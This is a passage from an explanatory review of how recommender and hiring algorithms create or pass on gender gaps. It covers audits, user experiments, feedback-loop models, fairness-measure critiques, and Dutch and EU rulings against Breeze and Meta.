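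The audit covers only the gap that remains between similar women and men. Bied and colleagues had to leave out people whose gender could be predicted almost with certainty from their other characteristics, because these people had no good match of the opposite sex. That reduced the sample of hired job seekers from 41,787 to 25,783. The people left out were probably concentrated in the most segregated kinds of work, so the audit can't show whether MUSE would widen the gap across the whole labour market.

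### Books and music

For books, an algorithm's apparent effect depends heavily on the baseline. Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, generated 50 recommendations for each of 1,000 users on several book sites. The table gives some of their figures for Goodreads, a social network for readers. The figures include any interaction with a book, such as adding it to a virtual shelf, and exclude books whose author's gender is unknown.

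| Books | Written by women |
|---|---|
| In the Library of Congress catalogue | 22.7% |
| On Goodreads | 37.7% |
| In the average user's profile | 44.8% |
| Recommended by an algorithm that matches similar users | 42.2% |
| Recommended by an algorithm that matches similar books | 49.1% |

Both algorithms recommended books by women more often than those books' share of either catalogue would predict. Compared with users' own reading, the first algorithm recommended them less often (a bias disparity of −0.06) and the second more often (+0.10). When the algorithms learned only from users' star ratings, women's share of recommendations fell to 36.4% and 40.0%, compared with 45.3% in users' profiles. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers knew the author's gender for only about 35% of the Goodreads books.

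In the journal version, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) also conclude that common algorithms tend to pass on to their recommendations at least some of each user's tendency to read books by women or men. The average across users can therefore be close to the baseline even when different people get very different lists.

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer), a study by Spotify staff and a Harvard researcher, compares recommended streams with those that users chose themselves, for example by searching. It covers 30 days of listening on Spotify from early April 2020. Women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 21.75% of self-chosen streams and 23.55% of recommended streams, a bias disparity of about +0.08 in their favour.

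The algorithm may not have caused the difference, because the recommended streams include playlists that human editors compiled. Genre could also explain it. About 40% of pop streams had a female artist or group member, compared with about 5% of rap and hip-hop streams. If recommendations replaced rap with pop in 5 of every 100 streams, the share of women and mixed groups would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, which is the whole difference. The data also count only tracks that people played for at least 30 seconds, so they omit recommendations that listeners ignored or quickly skipped.

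In *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists*, Bauer and Ferraro (2021) report that a widely used algorithm was more likely to pick music by men. This needn't contradict the Spotify figures, because an algorithm can recommend men most of the time and still recommend women more often than listeners choose them for themselves.

In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) tested whether music recommendation algorithms work equally well for female and male listeners, and found significant differences. They didn't measure the gender of the recommended artists.

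### When the baseline contains the algorithm

Once people have used a recommendation system for a while, their recorded choices are no longer unaided. Comparing recommendations with those records therefore understates the algorithm's bias, and does so more as the algorithm's influence grows. Suppose women would make up 40% of a recruiter's shortlists without recommendations, and an algorithm's lists are 30% women. If half of the recruiter's recorded choices come from those lists, the recorded choices will be 35% women. Comparing the algorithm with the records then gives a bias disparity of −0.14, when the true figure is −0.25. If the recruiter always followed the algorithm, the recorded choices would be 30% women and the bias disparity would be zero.

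The problem, known as algorithmic confounding, also distorts tests of new algorithms. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) warns that new algorithms score better on data from an existing system's users if they resemble that system. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) likewise treats the existing system as a hidden influence on test results. A new algorithm with the same gender skew as the old one may therefore look neutral when tested against users' records.

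Separating recommended choices from self-chosen ones, as the Spotify researchers did, removes only the direct influence of recommendations. People may search for an artist they first heard in a recommendation. Among 200,000 American subscribers, those whose recommended streams included more women also chose more women themselves. Epps-Darling and colleagues say this result isn't causal. The recommendations may have shaped people's tastes or followed them, and the two kinds of listening come from the same 28-day period.

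The choice of data can reverse the result. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study of whether algorithms recommend less music from a listener's own country than the listener already plays. The earlier study used data from Last.fm, a website popular with music enthusiasts, and found that the algorithm NeuMF recommended less local music than people played. With data from the streaming service Deezer and ten recommendations per user, NeuMF recommended more local music than people played, on average, in all three countries tested.

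Whether recommendations favoured local music also depended on the length of the list and the definition of "local". For German listeners on Deezer, NeuMF favoured local music when researchers classified artists by country of origin, but disfavoured it when they used the country where the artist was mainly active. The Deezer records also included recommended streams, so the baseline did not consist only of unaided choices. Gender labels are less ambiguous than country labels, but many authors and artists have no gender label, and those who lack one may not be typical.

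The French employment study has a cleaner baseline than the Jobindex one because the employment service wasn't sending out MUSE's recommendations. At Jobindex, even the recruiters who skipped the list were shown it at the start of the search, and they may have picked up search habits from using it on other jobs. A search engine also selected the CVs they saw, so their choices weren't entirely unaided.

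A platform could get a better baseline by withholding recommendations from a random group of new users. Their choices would still depend on the search function and on what friends or colleagues recommend, so the baseline would show what people choose without this one algorithm, not what they would choose in a world without any algorithms. The group would also have to be large enough, and go without recommendations long enough, for its habits to develop separately.

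## How users respond to recommendations, and what the algorithm learns from them

At Jobindex, recruiters decided when to look at the algorithm's list, so we can't tell from the records how much the list changed their choices. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding what each participant sees. If they randomly choose which candidates on a list are women, and participants still pick women and men at clearly different rates, the difference must come from the participants.

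### Lists with equal numbers of women and men

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (*What You See Is What You Get?*, 2019) ran an experiment of this kind with more than 4,900 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 occupations and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The profiles described similar training and experience, and the researchers randomly gave each a woman's or man's name. Each list contained two, four or six women, and 100 people saw each kind of list for each occupation.

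With four women and four men on the list, participants who ignored gender would pick women half the time on average.

| Occupation | Women in the actual workforce | Women among the four picks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% | below 0.001 |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% | below 0.001 |
| Urologist | 9% | 47% | 0.005 |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% | 0.013 |
| Software engineer | 19% | 53% | 0.46 |
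| Plumber | 4% | 50% | 0.51 |

When choosing plumbers and software engineers, participants picked women roughly in proportion to their share of the list, even when the list was unbalanced. So a gender gap in these picks would come almost entirely from the list, and balancing the list would remove it. When choosing gynaecologists and nannies, female participants favoured women whether the list had two, four or six of them.

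The results for urologists and dermatologists are much weaker. Nearly all the evidence on urologists comes from six participants who picked no women, when chance would produce one or two. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 14 occupations.

The experiment could also have missed modest biases, because each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points. A preference as strong as the Swiss recruiters' (a 7% gap) would lower women's share of the picks from 50% to about 48%, a drop too small for this experiment to detect. In some occupations, female and male participants had opposite preferences that cancelled each other out.

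Peng and colleagues found no significant bias in first choices for any occupation. They suggest that people judge their first choice on competence and become more biased in later ones, perhaps from fatigue. But for gynaecologist, women made up 59% of first choices and 60% of all choices. The bias in first choices probably failed to reach significance because they were only a quarter of the total. All these choices were hypothetical, so they had no consequences for the participants.

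### The same candidates in a different order

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, kept the candidates the same and changed their order. They asked 1,079 Mechanical Turk workers to act as employers, using the records of real candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. For each of three jobs (moving assistance, event staffing and shopping), each participant picked four people from a list of seven men and three women.

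Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order and others a random one. A third group saw an order from LinkedIn's "fair ranking" algorithm, which put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. The researchers had chosen lists on which TaskRabbit ranked most of the women in the bottom half, so the effect on a typical list would probably be smaller.

For moving jobs, women were 10.3% of first choices with TaskRabbit's ranking and 27.7% with the fair ranking. Their share of all four choices rose much less, from 23.3% to 28.5%, so the fair ranking makes the most difference when an employer hires only one person. A random ranking raised women's share of all four choices to 27.3%, so most of the fair ranking's gain in that share came from dropping TaskRabbit's ranking.

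The effect of the fair order also depended on the candidates' records. When women and men had similar records, the fair order raised women's share of the four picks for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. When the women had completed far fewer tasks than the men, the share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. This comparison was exploratory.

Other participants saw the same lists with the genders reversed, so that three men had the women's records and positions. Comparing the two versions can separate the effect of the order from the effect of participants' preferences. The table gives the share of the four picks for moving jobs that went to the three candidates of the minority gender.

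| The three minority candidates | TaskRabbit's order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Men with the same records | 26.2% | 30.9% |

Starting from women in TaskRabbit's order, changing the candidates to men adds 2.9 percentage points and changing the order adds 5.2. Changing both adds 7.6, close to the sum of the separate effects, because participants favoured men by about the same amount under either order. For event staffing, participants favoured women. With TaskRabbit's order, three women got 29.9% of the picks and three men with the same records got 25.4%.

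These hiring decisions were simulated, and participants thought a 15-cent bonus depended on their picks. In a sample of 100 detailed comments, about 12% of participants said they had deliberately balanced women and men. Some had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Recruiters filling real vacancies may behave differently.

### Do users want less gendered recommendations?

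When an algorithm recommends a career or course, the user's gender may influence the recommendation, and the user then decides whether to accept it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, tested how 202 students at an American university reacted to recommended degree subjects. They randomly assigned most students to one of two systems. The "gender-aware" system learned only from people of the student's own gender, while the "debiased" system learned from everyone and removed a component associated with gender from each user's profile.

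In both systems, a profile is a list of numbers, $p$, that summarises what a person likes. If $v$ is the direction from the average man's profile to the average woman's, with length 1, the debiased profile is

$$p' = p-(p\cdot v)\,v.$$

This moves everyone to the same position along the line from the average woman to the average man, without changing their other tastes.

Each student got three recommendations and said whether they would consider each subject. A "yes" scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and "no" 0. The average score was 0.372 for the gender-aware system and 0.279 for the debiased one, a quarter lower. Students were also less willing to consider subjects they thought the other gender dominated (0.23) than those they thought their own gender dominated (0.36).

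Wang and colleagues conclude that removing bias from an algorithm isn't enough if users are biased themselves. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. About 82% of the students had already settled on a subject, so they were unlikely to want any new suggestion. The debiased system also left out the part of the model that favours popular subjects, so students may have turned down its suggestions because they were obscure.

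Both systems were also very inaccurate. The journal version, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), tests them on past data, using a scale on which 1 is perfect. The gender-aware system scored 0.0016 and the debiased one 0.0024, while three random recommendations from the 1,380 possible subjects would score about 0.0015. If neither system could identify subjects that suited a student, the experiment provides little evidence about whether students would reject a suitable subject because of its gender balance.

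Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, repeated the experiment with a better comparison. They recommended adult education courses to 762 German speakers, about half of them women, and used the same model for both versions. The model predicts how much user $i$ will like course $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j+c_j+c_j^{g},$$

where $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the match between the user's tastes and the course, $c_j$ is the course's general popularity, and $c_j^{g}$ is its extra appeal to people of the user's gender. The debiased version sets $c_j^{g}$ to zero. When earlier participants had the chance to pick a course on baking a vegan Black Forest cake, 38% of women and 9% of men did so. Removing the gender term should move that course down women's lists and up men's.

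Women were less satisfied with the debiased recommendations, while men had no clear preference. The published tables imply that debiasing lowered women's satisfaction by about 0.4 points more than men's on a seven-point scale. This difference explains only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Half the participants read a short explanation of gender bias before seeing their recommendations, but it had no significant effect.

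The difference between women and men may come from the training data rather than from gender itself. The model was trained on 210 women and 74 men, so it may have predicted women's tastes better, and its predictions for them may have worsened more when Krause and colleagues removed the gender term. They suggest testing this by training one model mostly on women and another mostly on men. Like the American students, their participants only stated a preference and didn't have to enrol in a course, pay for it or explain it to friends.

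### Clicks on stereotyped adverts

Some evidence comes from real behaviour. Rathee, Banker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace*, argue that consumers reinforce an algorithm's gender bias when they click on stereotyped adverts. In one field experiment, they ran two versions of a Facebook advert for an astrologer, one mentioning a positive psychological trait and the other a negative one, without targeting either by gender.

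*Algorithms are Propagating Bias* (2025), the researchers' later summary, gives the results. Women made up 38.9% of the audience for the negative advert and 36.5% for the positive one. When the campaign aimed for clicks, the figures were 70.5% and 54.8%. The difference grew from 2.4 to 15.7 percentage points.

As in the paired-job trials, the audience figures can't show whether women were more willing than men to click on the negative version or whether Facebook's software wrongly predicted that they were.

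In another part of the research, 46 women and 41 men searched for products online and chose their favourite from the first 20 results. Independent raters judged that the women's results had more negative associations than the men's, and that the products the women chose had more than those the men chose. This is weak evidence that the women accepted a stereotype. If 30% of the women's results and 20% of the men's had negative associations, choosing at random would, on average, produce the same gap of 10 percentage points in the products chosen. A better test would show women and men the same products.

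A University of Utah press release, *New study shows algorithms promote gender bias, and that consumers cooperate* (2023), describes the overall process as a "self-perpetuating loop". To confirm the loop, researchers would have to follow an algorithm as it learned from the new clicks and check whether its later recommendations became more skewed.

### What happens when the algorithm retrains

As with InstaJob, platforms record users' responses to recommendations. When the algorithm retrains on those records, its earlier recommendations influence its later ones, which then influence users' next responses. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

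Suppose women and men are equally suitable for a job, but recruiters respond to 10% of the men they see and 9% of the women. An algorithm fills 1,000 places in each round. It divides them equally in the first round, and after that in proportion to the number of responses each group got in the previous round.

| Round | Places for women | Places for men | Responses to women | Responses to men | Ratio of responses |
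|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 45 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 474 | 526 | 43 | 53 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 448 | 552 | 40 | 55 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 396 | 604 | 36 | 60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 279 | 721 | 25 | 72 | 0.35 |

The recruiters behave the same way in every round, but the ratio of responses falls from 0.90 to 0.35. The algorithm keeps wrongly treating a low number of responses as a sign of low appeal, even when women got fewer responses partly because they had fewer places.

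A more careful algorithm would divide each group's responses by its places. It would find rates of 9% and 10% every time, and if it shared out the places in proportion to those rates, women would get 474 places in every round after the first. The ratio of responses would stay at 0.81. A feedback loop can therefore preserve a gap without making it grow. (The careful algorithm would still have learned the recruiters' prejudice, which is the label bias that arises even in a single round.)

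Researchers often simulate longer feedback loops because platforms rarely publish how a gender gap changes as an algorithm retrains. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that reports gender results. The simulated system suggests connections between people, like LinkedIn's. Over time, its suggestions favoured men, the majority group, because people with many connections attracted more. Adjusting the algorithm for fairness improved the overall result, but the minority was still at a disadvantage in the long run. Because men were the majority, the result may reflect group size rather than anything specific to gender.

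Holzleitner and colleagues ran their own simulation on data about films, music and shopping to study whether popular items crowd out others. Each simulated user picks one item at random from a list of 30, and the algorithm then retrains. They found that re-ranking the lists could have a lasting benefit if suitably configured. But their users have no preferences among the listed items, so the simulation can't show how an algorithm would interact with prejudiced recruiters. Both simulations depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose.

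### Connecting with people of one's own gender

A feedback loop can create a gap between men and women even if users don't favour men. People often connect with others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. If one gender is in the minority and an algorithm recommends people who already have many connections, homophily can do much more harm than it would by itself.

Suppose women make up 40% of a network's existing members and 40% of its new ones. Everyone is half as likely to connect with a suggested person of the other gender as with one of their own. If suggestions reflect the membership, 25% of men's new connections and 57% of women's are with women. Overall, women receive about 38% of new connections, slightly less than their share of members.

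Now suppose the algorithm suggests women and men in proportion to the connections each group received in the last round. In the next round women receive 36% of connections, and their share keeps falling until it settles at 20%. Without homophily their share would have stayed at 40%, and without the popularity-based suggestions it would have stayed at 38%. Neither cause alone produces much of the gap, so assigning most of it to either one would be misleading.

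Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) studied this combination in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, using Instagram data and a mathematical model of a growing network. They proved that, for a given minority share and degree of homophily, the minority is more under-represented among the best-connected users when the network grows with recommendations than when it grows without them. Some under-representation would arise anyway, because people follow popular accounts without prompting.

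The Instagram data come from a real network, but growth without recommendations had to be modeled, because nobody can observe how the same people would have connected if Instagram had never made suggestions.

### First messages in online dating

*Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) models who sends the first message on a heterosexual dating site. In the model, a small gap between women and men can grow even though both follow identical rules. The model contains no data and no algorithm that retrains, so the feedback comes from users reacting to each other.

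Each user is comfortable with a certain number of new contacts, counting both those they start and those they receive. The model sets this number at 1. Let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be the average rates at which the two genders send first messages, and $s$ the rate at which users expect to receive them. When both genders behave alike,

$$\frac{dr_x}{dt}=(1-r_x-r_y)\,|s-r_y|,\qquad \frac{dr_y}{dt}=(1-r_x-r_y)\,|s-r_x|.$$

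The term in brackets makes people send more messages until they have as many contacts as they want. The other term sets how quickly they change, which depends on how far the messages they receive are from what they expected.

Suppose men start by sending slightly more messages than women, and so receive slightly fewer. If both receive fewer than they expected, men fall further short of their expectations, so they increase their own messages faster and the gap widens. If both receive more than they expected, women exceed their expectations by more and start to catch up.

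The table shows the equations' results if men start at 0.11 and women at 0.09, a gap of 0.02 and a ratio of 1.22.

| Expected incoming rate ($s$) | Men's final rate | Women's final rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

Tan and colleagues measure amplification by the gap, which grows in the last three rows, but the ratio does not always grow with it. At 0.6, the gap is five times as large only because everyone sends five times as many messages, so the ratio stays the same. At 0.9, the gap doubles, but the two genders become more equal in relative terms. With these starting rates, the ratio grows only if people expect roughly half of their contacts to come from others.

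The model also assumes, questionably, that people who receive more messages than they expected send more themselves. If they send fewer instead, the gap grows regardless of what people expect.

To explore the effects of a platform's design, the researchers simulated 5,000 users who could each contact only a few others, three on average. Most users ended up sending either no first messages or as many as they could handle. The researchers infer that showing people a small, personalised set of candidates could make amplification more likely. But the average gap between the genders was similar to that in the basic model. Small candidate sets may therefore mostly increase differences between individuals, and the simulation only weakly supports the claim that they widen the gender gap.

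The model can show that feedback is enough to enlarge a small gap, but not what caused the gap or why men were ahead. Testing the model would require long-term records of the messages people send and receive, and measures of how many they expect.

### Dividing a gap after many rounds

The earlier definitions of the algorithm's share usually compare two situations at a single point in time. After several rounds of recommendations and user responses, the share depends on when the comparison starts.

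In round 10 of the recruiter example, women have 0.39 times as many places as men, and recruiters respond to them 0.9 times as often, so women get 0.35 times as many responses (0.39 × 0.9). On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm accounts for 90% of this gap and the recruiters for 10%. Training the recruiters to treat women equally in that round would raise the ratio of responses only to 0.39.

But if the recruiters had treated women equally from the start, the ratio would have been 1 in every round, so by that comparison they are responsible for the whole gap. If the algorithm had always divided the places equally, the ratio would have been 0.9, so the algorithm is responsible for most of the gap too. The one-round split is still useful for predicting what a change would do in the next round, but it is a poor guide to how the gap arose.

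What users have seen can also change their behaviour. Krause and colleagues cite research by Kay and colleagues, who found that the gender balance of image search results affected people's beliefs about the real proportion of women in an occupation. Suppose recruiters who have seen few women for nine rounds start responding to 8% of them instead of 9%, while their response to men stays at 10%. An auditor who arrived in round 10 would see recruiters responding to women 20% less often than to men and might attribute the whole gap to the recruiters' own attitudes, even though the earlier lists caused half of it.

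Matched-profile audits and experiments with a fixed list can also measure only how people respond now, not how they came to respond that way. The audit of Chinese job boards comes closest to showing a feedback loop, but its profiles followed a script, so it couldn't show how real job seekers' preferences might change.

A platform could measure the cumulative effect by randomly assigning different algorithms to separate regions for many rounds and retraining each one only on its own region's data. Randomising individual users would work less well, because users assigned to different algorithms would deal with the same recruiters, whose habits would reflect both.

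## Whether the separation is sound, and whether it settles responsibility

Outcome tests, audits and comparisons with the choices users make without recommendations are all meant to isolate the part of a gender gap that the algorithm causes. Some critics doubt that this part can be isolated, and others accept the measurement but object to what companies conclude from it. In 2025, two European equality bodies ruled against Meta on evidence that did not separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices.

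### The case for separating

Suppose two platforms each give recruiters lists on which 20% of the candidates are women. On the first platform, women are 20% of the people with the right skills. On the second, women are 30% of the people with the right skills, but the scores underrate them. The lists look equally unbalanced, and only a measure that separates scoring errors from the make-up of the workforce shows that the second platform has a fault its engineers could fix.

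The separation also makes it harder for a company to hide errors in its scores. A platform decides who gets a notification, but it can't make a job seeker apply or a recruiter reply. If the final gap in hiring were the only measure, a company with faulty scores could blame the whole gap on society, and removing every error might barely narrow it.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that LinkedIn's equal-treatment standard could preserve the status quo and even unintentionally harm underrepresented members. They reply that equal treatment is only the starting point, which stops the algorithms from adding to society's existing bias while other parts of the product promote more equal results.

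This is a reasonable plan, but outsiders can check only the first half. The 2023 paper gives examples of the second half, such as re-ranking candidates so that each page of a recruiter's results has the same gender mix as the whole qualified group, but leaves the details to future work. A company could meet every requirement that the paper states as a formula by treating everyone equally in LinkedIn's sense and doing nothing else.

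### Is gender something one can switch?

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann attack modularity, the assumption that changing one arrow in a causal diagram doesn't alter the others. A diagram might have one arrow from gender to career breaks and another from career breaks to the score. The causal definitions of the algorithm's share depend on modularity because a researcher calculates how much each route contributes by changing one arrow and leaving the rest alone.

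Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex isn't modular, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. Similarly, scoring more goals than the other side is what winning a football match consists of, not a cause of winning. On this view, expectations about who looks after children, or who suits which work, partly make up the social category "woman", so nobody can change a person's sex while keeping all of those expectations fixed.

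This goes further than the worry that it may be incoherent to imagine the same person with a different gender. Even if one could imagine it, there might be no "gender alone" whose effect a researcher could measure.

The objection does little to weaken outcome tests, which compare real women with real men who have the same score. It also doesn't undermine the audit of Chinese job boards. Zhang and Kuhn changed the gender entry on a form and the name to match, and the boards recommended different jobs. That result doesn't depend on what gender is, because it concerns what the software does with the entry.

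Plecko and Bareinboim's decomposition is much more vulnerable because calculating the indirect effect requires the work histories that women would have had as men. If work history is part of what makes up gender, the line between direct and indirect effects is a modelling choice rather than a fact about the world. A defender could still use the same kind of model to predict what would happen if engineers removed work history from the inputs, since that involves changing the software rather than imagining a change in anyone's gender.

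The objection most weakens the inference that an algorithm can't discriminate against women if gender has no direct effect on what it recommends. Suppose a feed ignores the gender setting but promotes posts in an assertive style, and people in that society expect women to be modest and dislike them when they aren't. The feed then penalises women for meeting an expectation that is part of being a woman there. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether assertiveness is relevant to the feed's purpose, which a causal estimate can't show.

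Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's approach has a difficulty too, because someone has to decide which features make up gender and which merely accompany it. If the women on a platform happen to be younger than the men, their age is probably not part of their gender, but it is harder to say whether part-time work is. A company and its critics could easily disagree about what makes up gender, and they couldn't settle the disagreement with platform data.

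### Measures that preserve bias

In their 2021 article *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell classify fairness measures by whether an algorithm that predicted its labels perfectly would always satisfy them. They call a measure bias preserving if it would, because an algorithm that exactly reproduced past inequality would then pass, and bias transforming if the algorithm could fail.

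Suppose a manager hired 30% of male applicants and 15% of equally good female applicants. An algorithm that reproduced every one of those decisions would be calibrated between groups and would satisfy equalized odds, so both measures are bias preserving. The algorithm would fail a requirement of equal selection rates, because the rate for women would be half the rate for men.

Wachter and colleagues argue that European equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to prevent new discrimination. A company that chooses a bias-preserving measure may therefore need to justify the unequal results it allows. One alternative they favour is conditional demographic disparity, which checks whether a disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted, within subgroups of comparable people. The ratio in the Jobindex study is a similar measure.

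But a platform can easily satisfy a bias-transforming measure without helping anyone. In the earlier example with 2,000 members, the algorithm notified 120 suited women and 250 suited men. The platform could equalise those numbers by also notifying 130 women who lack the skills for the job. Few of them would apply and fewer would hear back, so the gap in responses would hardly change. An outcome test would show that these additional women did much worse than the men. Limiting the comparison to similar people helps, but then someone has to define "similar", which was the main weakness of the Jobindex figures.

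So the objection is a good reason to describe the result of measuring calibration more modestly, but not to stop measuring it. LinkedIn calls its standard "equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates", but if recruiters are prejudiced, equally suitable women may count as less qualified.

This also makes a platform accountable for the measure. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, lists the choice of what to predict and the choice of fairness metrics and thresholds among the design decisions that can reflect discriminatory bias.

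### Acting on the results of past injustice

Deborah Hellman's objection applies even if the scores are accurate and the labels record what the platform meant them to. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by acting on its results. One of her examples is an insurer that treats victims of domestic violence as bad risks. The insurer didn't cause the violence and may be right about the risk, but it uses the wrong these people have suffered as a reason to disadvantage them further.

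Public employment services face the same problem. Xenidis describes an Austrian employment agency prototype that predicted people's job prospects to help caseworkers decide how to distribute support. Researchers found that it discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. Suppose single mothers' prospects are poor partly because employers unfairly avoid hiring them. If they then lose support because of a low prediction, the agency adds to the harm, even if the prediction is correct.

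When LinkedIn's team write that equal treatment keeps their algorithms from "compounding" society's bias, they mean that the scores don't exaggerate existing differences. Calibrated scores can still compound an injustice in Hellman's sense. In the earlier example of prejudiced recruiters, the algorithm that accurately predicted the recruiters' behaviour left women with 45 fewer responses, in addition to those they had already lost to the prejudice itself.

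Hellman treats compounding as one reason against an action, so a large enough benefit, such as saving job seekers a lot of wasted effort, could outweigh it.

The duty is also hard to apply, because it covers only differences that result from injustice. Suppose an algorithm gives many women low scores for distant jobs because women have tended not to apply for them. Some of those women may prefer to work near home, while others may turn the jobs down because they have an unfair share of the childcare. The scores look the same in both cases, but acting on them compounds an injustice only in the second. To follow Hellman's principle, a platform would have to find out how much of the difference comes from each cause, which is harder than finding errors in the scores.

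Her objection can't show that separating causes is a mistake, because it relies on such a separation itself. It does show that "the platform did nothing wrong" doesn't follow from "the algorithm made no error".

### How European law defines the wrong

European equality law doesn't take that step either. Directive 2006/54/EC, the main European Union law on equal treatment of women and men at work, covers direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Neither requires intent to discriminate.

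*Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026), a set of training slides, illustrates the difference between direct and indirect discrimination. An employer that wants to hire only men as AI developers discriminates directly. One that requires developers to be at least 1.75 metres tall discriminates indirectly, as does one whose software calculates a "talent score" that falls if someone has worked part-time, taken family leave or earned low pay in earlier jobs. Such a score could predict performance reviews quite well and still put women at a disadvantage.

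A company can justify a practice of this kind by passing a test with three parts:

1. The practice serves a legitimate aim.
2. It is an appropriate way to achieve that aim, meaning that it actually works.
3. It is necessary, which includes asking whether a workable alternative would do less harm.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) write in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that courts accept many aims as legitimate, though the EU's Court of Justice has held that a purely economic aim isn't enough. Companies have more trouble with the second and third parts.

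The case in their title concerns whether a platform may pass on its users' preferences. Breeze is a Dutch dating app that shows each user a few profiles a day. An algorithm chooses the profiles by learning from users' past likes. Most users are light-skinned. In 2023 the company told the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, that the algorithm was probably showing dark-skinned users less often because people tend to prefer partners of their own ethnicity. The algorithm had no access to users' photographs or information about their ethnicity.

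The Institute accepted that the law lets users have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but found that Breeze's algorithm discriminated indirectly and that the company had to prevent this. Yu and Saint-Jacques define a gap that an algorithm has learned accurately from users' choices as human bias, but the Institute held the company responsible for its part in passing that bias on.

The decision has limits as a precedent. The Institute relied on Breeze's own suspicions, with no statistical analysis, and Breeze didn't try to justify the effect, so the Institute never decided whether it was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have succeeded if it had tried. Finding people suitable dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm presumably produces more matches than chance would. The dispute would have been about whether the algorithm was necessary, including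 whether Breeze had looked properly for a less harmful one.

### The Dutch ruling on Meta

On 18 February 2025 the same Institute ruled on Facebook's job adverts in opinion 2025-17. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had complained about adverts for mechanics, receptionists and other workers that Facebook showed mostly to one gender.

Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarised the result in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated displaying job adverts as a service, which brings it under Dutch equality law. It decided that Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that Meta Ireland, the company responsible for Facebook's adverts in Europe, had failed to refute it.

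Under Article 19 of the directive, people who complain of discrimination must first establish facts from which it may be presumed. The other side must then prove that it did not break the law. Global Witness's experiments were weak evidence about the cause of the skew, but that mattered less in the legal procedure because the rule puts the burden of explaining the skew on Meta, which has the scores and the delivery records.

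A company can meet this burden. In October 2023 the Institute considered a complaint from a dark-skinned student at the Free University in Amsterdam, who alleged that exam-monitoring software had trouble recognising her face. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the university rebutted the presumption by proving that the software had disadvantaged her no more than light-skinned students.

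One of Meta's two public arguments concerns advertisers. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, a CNN report by Dotto, quotes a 2023 statement that the company doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. The restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. This doesn't answer the complaint, because the advertisers had not tried to exclude anyone. The skew arose when Facebook chose which eligible users would see each advert.

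The other argument, that Facebook shows people the adverts most likely to interest them, is better because it could provide a legitimate aim. It doesn't change the fact that women saw fewer adverts for some jobs, though, and Meta would still have to show that its way of predicting interest was appropriate and necessary. That is difficult because the algorithm learns from users' clicks and, without monitoring, can reinforce the stereotypes behind them, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes.

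The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. This reasoning makes the company responsible because it runs the system and can examine it, so nobody had to calculate how much of the skew began with the algorithm.

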